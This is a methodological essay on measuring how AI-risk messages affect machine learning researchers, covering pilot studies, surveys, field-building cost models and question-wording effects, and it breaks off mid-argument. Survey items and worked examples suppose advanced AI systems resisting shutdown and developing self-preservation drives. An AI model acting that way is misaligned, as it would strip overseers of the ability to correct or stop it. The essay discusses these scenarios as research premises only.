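# Choosing outcome measures for experiments that test AI risk messages on researchers

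## What these experiments are and what they have measured so far

An AI risk message is a text, talk or conversation which argues that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. It might be a short essay on why a capable system would resist being shut off, a recorded lecture, or a magazine excerpt. Since 2022, a handful of experimenters have shown such messages to machine learning researchers, the people who design and train AI systems, and recorded the response. The outcome measure is what experimenters record to judge whether the message had an effect. The choice of measure matters because a researcher can enjoy an essay, agree with it, and report more worry after reading it without changing what they do.

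The interest in researchers comes mostly from field-building, which means increasing the number, quality and standing of people working on AI safety. Machine learning researchers already have many of the technical skills that safety research needs, but many have had little contact with the arguments for AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Participants who were less familiar with the term tended more to call catastrophic risks overstated (a weak correlation, −0.23). Unfamiliarity may cause scepticism, in which case a good introduction should reduce it, or people who already worry may seek out the literature. A survey can't separate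 these explanations, but an experiment can do so by presenting the argument to some researchers and not to others.

### How a randomised message experiment works

The experimenters recruit participants and use a computer to randomly assign each one to receive either the message or something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, both in their prior views and in traits the experimenters did not measure. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. The average difference is called the treatment effect.

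A control group that reads nothing differs from the message group in two ways, because it has neither met the argument nor spent ten minutes reading. Experimenters therefore often give the control group a text of similar length on an unrelated subject. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested US adults on science funding and satellite cybersecurity rather than AI risk, used a careful version of this control. Some participants used an AI tool that builds personalised what-if scenarios about the policy issue, and others read an expert vignette. A placebo group used the same tool to imagine meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours, so it got the novelty of the tool without the policy content.

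Opinions usually arrive as ratings, and scales differ between studies, so experimenters often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers normally vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean rating after the message} - \text{mean rating after the control text}}{\text{SD of the ratings}}$$

Field's participants rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Before they read anything, the average rating was 3.13, with an SD of 1.19. A message that lowered the average by 0.24 points would have an effect of 0.2 SD, which is roughly what would happen if one reader in four lowered their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same.

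Effects on actions are simpler to express, because a person either does the thing or doesn't, so the effect is the difference between two percentages, in percentage points. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analyses an experiment in which New York community college students received extra emails and text messages about applying for financial aid. The messages raised the share who filed the form by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Submitting a form out of politeness is much harder than giving a polite rating.

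### Four families of outcome

Outcome measures for AI risk messages fall into four families:

- Stated concern is how worried participants say they are, or how probable they say a catastrophe is. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They adapted the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%.
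- Premise agreement is whether a participant accepts one specific step in an argument. A sample item from Field reads "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."
- Policy support is whether a participant favours a particular rule, norm or spending decision. An experimenter could ask whether the US government should back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which is the request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies.
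- A behavioural measure is a recorded action. Submitting an application to MATS or SPAR would count. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists both as programmes that pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project.

The same sentence can be used in two families of outcome measures. A participant who ticks "support" next to the pacing request gives an opinion about policy, while one who signs a public statement containing the request takes an action, and colleagues can see their name.

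Even in ordinary surveys with no message, answers can differ greatly depending on the question. In RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an analysis of free-text answers from AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The samples and dates differ, and the answers are compatible, since someone can worry most about misinformation and still want frontier labs to slow down. But an experimenter who had asked only one of the questions would get a lopsided picture of the profession.

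### The 2022 pilot

The earliest test of risk messages on this population that field-builders still discuss is a small pilot from December 2022. Vael Gates, who had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risk arguments, ran it with Collin Burns. They drew authors at random from three major machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and had about 28 of them go through eight introductory pieces on AI safety. Everyone got the same eight in a set order. For each piece, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Combining the three ratings gave roughly this ranking:

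1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI*
2. Gates's own talk on how researchers perceive AI, about level with Sam Bowman's essay urging language-processing researchers to engage with safety concerns
3. John Schulman's *Frequent Arguments About Alignment*, about level with Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
4. Paul Christiano's talk on current work in alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want)
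5. Ajeya Cotra's *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*
6. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material, written by and for machine learning researchers, over philosophical material. This fits the written comments, in which participants wanted empirical evidence and disliked speculation and an emphasis on fears. The finding is useful for choosing what to send to researchers one doesn't know.

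The pilot doesn't show that any piece changed anyone's view of the risk. It had no control group, and it didn't record any actions participants took. It also didn't ask about the risk before and after each piece, so it would have missed any change. Because every participant read everything, a change of mind by the end could have come from any of the eight pieces, or from their order, since a reader who has just finished seven introductions to alignment will judge the eighth differently. A researcher who thinks extinction from AI is impossible could give Steinhardt's series a 7 for agreement and still think so. Another could give Carlsmith's talk a 3 but raise their estimate of the risk from 1% to 5%. The ratings would then rank Steinhardt's series higher, even though only Carlsmith's talk had changed anyone's view.

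Online commenters noted that the best-liked piece said very little about existential risk, while the two most direct about it, by Cotra and Carlsmith, came last. One commenter observed that an article that didn't mention AI risk could have won. Another suggested replacing the agreement question with "how much did this change your mind?" I think the pattern is weaker than these comments imply, because Gates's talk came second and dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout.

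One commenter guessed that uncontroversial pieces might get researchers thinking about the subject and make them more receptive to the stronger arguments some months later. Testing this would require a later measurement, which the pilot did not include.

### Randomised evidence on researchers

As far as the published record from 2025 and 2026 shows, Field's survey contains the only randomised experiment that has tested AI risk messages on AI researchers. Its participants were mostly academics, with some industry staff and a few safety researchers. The survey software assigned each of them one short reading. Three of the readings were warnings: an excerpt from the same Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a WIRED article on a technique for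 blocking malicious uses of AI, was the control. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements that measured a mixture of stated concern and premise agreement. They also said how convincing they found the text.

After the reading, answers moved slightly towards more concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers responded more favourably to Russell's excerpt than to the other risk texts, but there was no clear sign that it shifted beliefs more.

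Field suggests that the experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. That is possible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per text. For comparison, *The As-If Machine* aimed for 300 people per group in order to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 SD. The same arithmetic with 22 per group gives

$$d_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{22}} \approx 0.84,$$

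which is about one full point on the five-point scale, an enormous shift to expect from a reading of under five minutes. Using each participant's earlier answer as a baseline helps. If the before and after answers correlate at 0.8, the threshold falls to around half an SD. An effect of 0.2 SD, which a field-builder might well care about, would still usually go undetected.

The choice of texts also weakens the comparison. Joy's essay is mainly about other technologies, and an article on malicious uses of AI is not a very neutral control. So the result is weak evidence against very large effects and provides little evidence about modest ones.

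Larger samples of researchers are feasible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024, recruiting them with neutral emails that revealed only that the topic was related to AI. An experiment that split a sample of that size into four groups could detect effects of about a third of a standard deviation, even without baseline answers.

Two other recent studies come close to the question without answering it. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares gave a talk on extinction risk from AI and then took part in a moderated conversation. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This is weak evidence about how researchers respond to such talks, because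 "expert" meant expert-level exposure to the risk arguments, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any discipline. There was also no control group, so some of the rise may be a demand effect, with people giving the answer they thought the organisers wanted. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) did study the right population. They interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but interviews of this kind don't estimate how a message changes opinions.

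None of these studies recorded an action or followed up with participants to see whether a change had lasted. Field lists the lack of follow-up as a limitation. No published randomised experiment on AI researchers seems to have tracked verified behaviour over time.

The closest evidence comes from outreach. Arkose, a field-building nonprofit that has since announced its closure for lack of funding, held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It found 179 of them by emailing people with papers at the same three conferences that Gates and Burns had drawn on. Only 52% of those called gave feedback, and 78% of that group, or about 40% of everyone called, said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. On a short form Arkose sent six months later, professionals also reported a variety of concrete actions. Actions are at least the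 right kind of outcome to measure, but these were self-reported, and people who accept a call about AI safety are probably already more interested in it than their colleagues. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of them would have taken the same steps anyway.

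## Decide what the message is meant to change

Experimenters need to decide what the message is for before they can choose a sensible outcome measure. Field-builders disagree about what they want researchers to do differently, and a message can succeed by one standard and fail by another. For example, an essay that gets a few PhD students to apply for fellowships might also convince their supervisors that safety research isn't serious.

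### Five purposes and their outcomes

The most common purpose of an AI risk message is to get more people working on safety. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free AI safety courses, estimates in *Startup studio* that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and calls for 100,000 by 2030. Asya Bergal (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, gives the usual argument for recruiting in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of that friend's career will probably achieve more than by spending the same time on safety work directly. The outcome that matches this purpose is the job a participant holds a year or two after the message. The closest early measure is whether the participant applies for a safety job or fellowship.

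Researchers can also contribute without changing jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, has run a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS and a prize competition on detecting trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model). It expected most participants to stay where they were and shift their research very slightly towards safety. A count of people who change jobs would miss a professor who devotes one project in five to safety. If a message is meant to cause such shifts, experimenters should compare the topics of participants' papers and grant proposals over the following years with those of a control group.

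Some researchers matter because of the decisions they make about other people's work. A professor who never writes safety papers may still review them, supervise students who want to write them, and vote on whether to hire people who do. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours treats academic standing as a sign of progress, and its *AI safety fieldbuilding* points out that safety research now appears regularly at NeurIPS and other major venues. Experimenters could measure standing by asking participants to score two abstracts of similar quality, only one of them about safety, or to say whether they would supervise a safety thesis. Questions about extinction would be mostly irrelevant, since a reviewer can think the risk negligible and still judge a safety paper sound.

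80,000 Hours also counts public concern from notable academics and attention from governments among the field's achievements. A message meant to bring about more of either should lead experts to back a policy measure in public. Suitable outcomes are policy support and, better, a signature on a public statement such as *Pacing the Frontier*. One famous scientist's signature may matter more here than fifty students' signatures.

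Other field-builders want researchers to understand the arguments better, whichever way that changes their views. When BlueDot Impact launched, it said it wanted more people working on pressing problems "in an informed way", and its *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* invited participants to "engage, evaluate and debate these arguments". Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, told Bergal that efforts to get people to think through the issues around transformative AI had gone quite well. To measure understanding, experimenters could ask participants to restate the argument accurately and give the best objection to it. The average effect on stated concern is a poor measure of understanding. If half the readers raise their estimate of the risk by ten points and the other half lower it by ten, the average effect is zero, even though every reader has changed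 their mind.

The best text can depend on which of these purposes the message is meant to serve. Steinhardt's series, the best-liked piece in the 2022 pilot, might greatly improve the topic's standing with reviewers but do little to raise concern about extinction.

### Quality-adjusted research years

Comparing programmes with such different results requires a common unit. The most detailed attempt is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which the Center for AI Safety uses in its cost-effectiveness models. One QARY is a year of research, or 2,000 hours, by a research scientist of average ability. The scientist works today, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep models from being fooled by inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less than this standard year. For one participant, the total over 60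 years is

$$Q = s \cdot a \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, k(t)\, d(t)\, dt$$

where:

- $s$ is the value of an hour of the participant's work relative to a research scientist's. The Center uses 1 for scientists, 10 for professors, and 0.1 for engineers and PhD students.
- $a$ is ability relative to the average machine learning researcher. The Center sets it to 1 for everyone in its professional programmes.
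- $h(t)$ is the amount of research the participant does in year $t$, where 1 is full-time.
- $r(t)$ is the relevance of the topic. Robustness has a relevance of 1 and trojans 10. Topics that the Center considers to have little bearing on safety can have a relevance of 0.
- $p(t)$ is productivity relative to the participant's peak, and $k(t)$ is the chance that the participant still works in AI.
- $d(t)$ is a discount for later work. The Center values research 20% less for each year of delay, so $d(t) = 0.8^t$.

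A programme's benefit is the sum of $Q$ over its participants, minus what that sum would have been without the programme.

The Center's simplest worked example is a $100,000 programme for 100 researchers, all of them average scientists who work at full productivity for 60 years. The example leaves out the discount. Without the programme, their research has a relevance of 0, and with it, 0.01. Each participant therefore contributes

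$$1 \times 1 \times \int_0^{60} 0.01\, dt = 0.6 \text{ QARYs}$$

and the programme as a whole produces 100 × (0.6 − 0) = 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars. A relevance of 0.01 could mean that all 100 researchers spend 1% of their time on robustness, or that one switches to it completely and the other 99 carry on as before. The benefit is the same either way, but a headcount would find nobody in the first case and one person in the second.

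Adding the 20% discount changes the result drastically. The integral of $0.8^t$ over 60 years is only about 4.5, so the benefit drops from 60 QARYs to 4.5. The Center's full estimates for its professional programmes fell by a similar factor, about 14, once it had allowed for discounting, changes in productivity and people leaving AI:

| Programme | Cost | Estimated QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
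| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

These estimates are very uncertain. The Center got its relevance figures by asking people with experience of the programmes what attendees worked on before and afterwards, and it called this an unreliable way to estimate such an important number. One reader of the code found that the social event's score depended on attendees' research becoming about 25% more relevant, which seemed a lot for a social. The Center recommended that later evaluations compare participants' research records with those of a control population.

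A randomised experiment could supply that comparison, but it would need to be large. If 1% of researchers would have moved into safety anyway and a message doubles this to 2%, experimenters would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is a large part of why they usually measure earlier outcomes, such as applications, as proxies for the ones they care about.

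The weights are another difficulty, because on the Center's numbers winning over one professor is worth as much as winning over a hundred engineers. Experimenters who accept this must weight their participants by seniority, and the result may then depend on what three or four professors do. QARYs also leave out the work of politicians and lobbyists, and any change in a reviewer who starts treating safety papers fairly, so they suit only the purposes that end in research.

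### Redirecting a career and accelerating one

Most organisations use a simpler count, the number of their alumni who now work on AI safety. The most informative example is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants to the course, at a cost of about £440 per student. It judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. It later checked alumni's online profiles and surveyed them in January 2024, and found 123 working on safety roughly full-time, a gain of 105.

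BlueDot then checked what the 105 had written in their applications. Only 20 had shown no interest in a safety career, and BlueDot believes most of them (all 20, according to its conclusion) wouldn't be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already hoped to work on safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot claims the course helped those applicants find good roles sooner and do better work.

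The course redirected the 20 and, at most, accelerated the 85. It cost £440 a head, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each additional person in safety, or £7,500 for each person redirected. Even the figure of 20 is a judgement made without a comparison group. Some of them might have entered the field anyway, because advances in language models were drawing many people towards AI at the time. All of them had also chosen to apply for a course on alignment, which most machine learning researchers have not done.

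Acceleration can still be valuable. Suppose each of the 20 does ten years of safety work and each of the 85 starts six months earlier. Redirecting then adds 200 person-years and accelerating adds 42.5. With the Center's 20% discount, the totals become about 80 and 40, because the months gained by accelerating come at the start. If only the next three years of research matter, the discounted totals are nearly equal. So the value of acceleration depends heavily on how soon one expects AI to transform research. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one person who expects AI to surpass top experts around 2028 would already give less priority to recruiting people at the start of their careers. Another replied that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research, and that newcomers can use AI models to catch up.

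Some programmes aim mainly to speed up participants' progress, as Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the MATS fellowship, said in response to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes. MATS measured this in its 2024 alumni analysis by asking how much sooner people had published. Ten per cent said more than six months sooner, and another 14% said one to six months.

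An experiment needs at least two follow-ups to tell whether a message redirected researchers into safety work or only brought forward moves they would have made anyway. For example, 10% of researchers who received a message might be doing safety work after six months, against 4% of the control group. If the shares after three years are 15% and 9%, the message has probably redirected people. If both are 15%, it only brought their moves forward. Thomas-Walters suggests recording the time to a first safety role, which can usually be found on public profiles without a survey.

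### Placement figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer figures cover many more people but have the same weakness. MATS reported in its 2026 call for applicants that 80% of participants who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the area. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role and no explanation of how BlueDot calculated the percentage or how many graduates it was based on. None of the 17 audited programmes had published data on a comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey that produced their results.

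As with Arkose's calls, the high rates may mainly reflect who took part. In an earlier MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. A newer survey of 123 alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, has the further problem that people chose whether to answer, and MATS itself treats its results as an upper bound. The alumni most often named better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24) as benefits.

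Attempts to estimate how many people a programme redirected give much lower numbers. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot had reached now have full-time safety roles. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the estimate. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), an outside evaluation that the camp commissioned, Holton and Yagudin judged that 5–10% of participants had plausibly become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000–30,000 each.

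Bergal's 2023 survey worked backwards, asking 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme that Coefficient funds among their four main influences. University groups were named most often, by 25%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, the most cited body of text, was named by 11%. The survey left out people who met the same influences and went elsewhere, so it can't show how often any of those influences leads someone into the field. Still, Bergal suspects that people who have only read about a career change online start to consider it seriously when they meet others at a similar stage. If so, the most realistic result of an essay may be that the reader goes to an event or a group meeting, and experimenters should record whether they do.

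Randomising who receives a message would solve the problem of motivated applicants, but it wouldn't show whether the field had grown, because a recruit may take a job that someone equally good would have filled. 80,000 Hours replies that good candidates are so scarce that the best applicant is much better than the next, especially for senior posts. In a review that Thomas-Walters cites, Weronika Żurek also finds the field short of senior mentors, and expects 2,000–2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. For established researchers, then, agreeing to mentor a fellow may be a better outcome measure than applying for a fellowship.

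### Objections to counting converts

A headcount counts every recruit equally, though field-builders generally believe that a few people do most of the important work. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* acknowledges that even its own measures of a strong participant, attendance and discussion leaders' judgement, are probably "highly lossy proxies for impact". A commenter who rates applicants for the training programme ML4Good said that the programme is run mostly for the best three people in a group of fifteen. When another commenter asked whether a few participants might account for most of a programme's impact, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help, so a programme may make more difference to those who barely got a place.

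It's also hard to identify the best people beforehand. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who reassessed 60 junior colleagues and found that the two who had done best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Experimenters should therefore record participants' publications and seniority before the message and report who responded as well as how many. They shouldn't expect to learn much about the top few, because no experiment of realistic size will include many of them.

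A more hostile objection is that recruits end up making AI more capable. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that the strongest engineering candidates sent to OpenAI and Anthropic may help to scale up those companies' technology, while the companies use their alignment work to look safety-conscious. The figures suggest that only a minority of fellowship alumni go directly into such work. Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 alumni profiles and roughly estimated that 4.5% were at frontier labs outside the safety teams. About eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, so these placements would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more damage than eight safety researchers did good. Critics of some lab safety work would dispute counting it as safety.

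Many established machine learning researchers already work on capabilities, and an essay about how powerful AI will soon be might make them keener to build it. 80,000 Hours mentions the related criticism that safety advocates have sped up AI progress by drawing attention to AI's economic potential. Follow-ups should therefore ask for the participant's employer, team and main project, and count moves into frontier capabilities work as a separate outcome, because a single item such as "now works at an AI lab" would not distinguish those moves from moves into safety work.

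Clumsy outreach may also put people off. Bergal lists alienating potential sympathisers among the harms of field-building, though she thinks the benefits have been much larger. 80,000 Hours adds that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It still thinks that people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious. That reassurance is weak because, as 80,000 Hours admits, people who don't get involved are hard to survey.

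An experiment can find researchers whom a message repels, because experimenters have a list of everyone who received it. They can ask all participants, including the control group, how rigorous they consider safety research and whether they would review a safety paper or meet a safety researcher. They can also count complaints and requests for no further contact. Experimenters should report both the average change and the share of people who moved away from the field. If a message attracts ten researchers in a hundred and repels five, reporting only the net gain of five leaves out a serious harm, especially if the five are senior. Dropouts can also bias comparisons between texts. In Field's survey, only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading. If one text drives off more sceptics than another, its remaining readers will look more favourable even if it changed nobody's mind.

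The deepest disagreement is over whether persuasion should be the goal. If the case for AI risk is mistaken, a message that raises concern and fills fellowships wastes talented people's time, but it would still count as a success on most of the measures above. Field-builders can reply that they have examined the arguments and find them good enough to act on, and that every campaign must assume some view of the facts. That reply will satisfy only people who share their view, and no experiment on messages can show whether that view is correct.

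Experimenters can at least check whether a message persuades for good reasons. They can ask about matters with known answers, such as the median probability of catastrophe that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey (5%), and see whether readers' answers become more accurate. They can also give some participants a version with a serious flaw in its reasoning. If the flawed version persuades just as well as the sound one, the message is probably persuading through its tone or its author's reputation, and readers' added concern is weak evidence that they understand the risk.

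## Write the questions on concern, premises and policy

Applications, papers and job moves take months or years to appear, so nearly every experiment will also ask participants for their views soon after they read the message. Their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In surveys of AI researchers, changing a few words has moved the average estimate of extinction risk more than reading an argument did in a poll of the US public.

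### Stated concern

A participant can think a catastrophe unlikely and still worry about it a great deal because so much is at stake, so experimenters should ask about probability and worry separately. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, combined the two when they asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The survey team acknowledges that the answers don't show whether these researchers thought it especially likely, especially harmful or both.

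People's answers to probability questions are unstable, even though the questions look more precise. In 2024 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and Nathan Young polled about 570 members of the US public in four rounds. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short texts, rated it, and then gave the estimate again. Ten of the texts argued for AI risk, and the eleventh was a control that argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

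In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. That is about 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least that wide would occur roughly 6% of the time. Among readers of the risk arguments, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, but this is a before-and-after change, not a treatment effect.

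An effect of that size would be very hard to detect in researchers. In the survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, researchers' answers to a similar question had an SD of 23 points. With that much variation and no baseline answers, experimenters would need about 4,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points, and the whole survey had only 2,778 respondents.

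Grace and Young also varied how people entered their estimates. Estimates changed far more, in both directions, when people used a slider than when they typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same point. This random movement doesn't bias the average, but it makes small effects harder to detect. Each button covers a range, so researchers must choose a number to represent it. For a button covering 5–25%, Grace and Young used something like the geometric mean of the two ends, about 11%, while the ordinary midpoint is 15%. That choice changes an answer by nearly four points, about three times the average shift that followed the arguments.

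People who saw buttons also gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Young suggests that the options "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look acceptable. Wide ranges would work especially badly for researchers, because half of them put the risk at 5% or less. Kestin and Soares used ranges as wide as 40–60% with their Harvard audience, and a researcher who moved from 2% to 10% could easily tick the same box twice. A text box that accepts decimals avoids both problems.

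### Wording effects among AI researchers

The best evidence on wording in the target population comes from the same AI Impacts surveys. The 2023 wave appears to be the newest with full results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, from October 2025, described the results of a 2024 wave as "coming soon". In 2023 the survey software randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

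| Cause named in the question | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways put together. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave the higher estimates. The 3.2-point gap between the means is too large to attribute to chance, and the medians differed in the same direction in 2022. A specific story of how things go wrong probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

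AI Impacts regards the answers as reassuringly similar, since every version supports the conclusion that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. That is fair for describing the profession, but an experimenter looking for an effect of two or three points has less room for error. If both groups answer the same question, its wording raises or lowers both averages and mostly leaves the difference between them unchanged. The exception is when the message and the question describe the same scenario. A text about losing control may do better on the loss-of-control question than on the general one simply because readers have just thought through that scenario. The general question is therefore safer for comparing texts on different dangers.

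Answers about dates depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that machines would outperform people at every task by certain years, and asked others when that chance would reach certain levels. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first format and 17 with the second. The combined forecast was 2047 for the question about every task but 2116 for one about automating every occupation, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Experimenters who want to know whether a message shortened participants' timelines should use one format throughout and compare their results only with studies that used the same one.

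The largest wording effect on record concerns very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which extinction estimates differed by a factor of about 750,000 depending on the format. Some people gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered as "1 in X". These participants were college graduates, and AI Impacts doubts that researchers who write 5% mean something tiny. Someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0 or 1, and the many researchers who answered 10% or 50% can't all have had trouble expressing small numbers. This argument supports the median but not the answers of researchers who enter 0 or 1, who are the sceptics a field-builder may most want to move.

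A good probability question specifies one outcome and one period, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Permanent loss of human control over the future needs its own question, with a sentence defining what would count. One reader of Grace and Young's polls complained that "substantially disempowered" could describe situations that aren't especially bad, and AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows to what extent its respondents had literal extinction in mind. Before the experiment, a few researchers should answer the draft questions and explain aloud how they interpret each one. AI Impacts tests its own questions this way.

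Experimenters must also decide how to count a change. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% both add four points to a total, but the first participant now thinks the catastrophe five times as likely. Converting each probability $p$ to log-odds reflects this:

$$\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the log-odds scale, a move from 1% to 5% counts as 1.65 and a move from 50% to 54% as only 0.16. Log-odds suit a population whose median answer is 5%, but an answer of zero has no log-odds, so experimenters must choose a small number beforehand to replace it. Percentage points are easier to explain, and they give more weight to the few people who make very large moves. With either average, experimenters can also report the shares of participants who moved up and down, to show whether a handful of people produced the result.

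### Asking how convincing a text was

Grace and Young's control text shows that ratings of a message, which the 2022 pilot relied on, can badly mislead. Participants rated how compelling they found each text from 1 to 5. The control text, which was about music production, came third out of eleven. But it came third from the bottom at raising people's estimates of the risk, which is roughly what you would expect from a text unrelated to catastrophe.

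The participants' ratings may have been reasonable. AI probably will contribute to music production, and one commenter pointed out that a reader could rate the text highly as an argument for that. The question "How compelling did you find this argument?" doesn't specify what the argument is supposed to prove, so readers have to decide for themselves. Other responses were harder to explain. For example, one participant rated a risk argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. All eleven average ratings fell between 2 and 3, so the ranking also depends on small differences between groups of about 45 people.

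This kind of rating is still useful for finding texts that participants consider badly written or insulting. But it is a poor outcome measure, because an experimenter who used it to decide which of Grace and Young's texts to send to researchers might have chosen the one about music.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. After Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. A balanced text may therefore do badly on stated concern even if it leaves readers much better informed, which matters when the purpose is understanding. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, perhaps because it quoted a figure of around 5%, well below the poll participants' average of 24%. The same text might not move the typical researcher, who already says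 5%. If a message includes a number, answers will probably drift towards it.

### Premise agreement

Questions about premises show which step of an argument a participant rejects. Two researchers may both put the risk at 1%, one because they expect no highly capable systems this century and the other because they expect such systems to be easy to switch off. The two need different essays, but experimenters can't distinguish them with a single question about concern.

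Field built nine such statements from the objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 of Gates's interviews. The answers show that people can agree with a general view without knowing or accepting a particular argument for it. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons for that concern, well or fairly well. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, which is close to what the term means. So people can hold a premise without knowing its name. Experimenters should describe the idea in ordinary words to measure belief, and use technical terms only to measure knowledge.

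A message can change a premise a great deal and barely change the conclusion. Suppose a participant reasons in three steps:

1. Researchers will build AI systems far more capable than people (probability 0.8).
2. If they do, those systems will resist being shut off (0.5).
3. If they resist, people will fail to stop them before a catastrophe (0.3).

The probability of catastrophe by this route is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. An essay on shutdown then raises the middle step from 0.5 to 0.7. That is a big change of mind, but the conclusion rises only to 0.168. In general, a change in one premise reaches the conclusion only after multiplication by the others:

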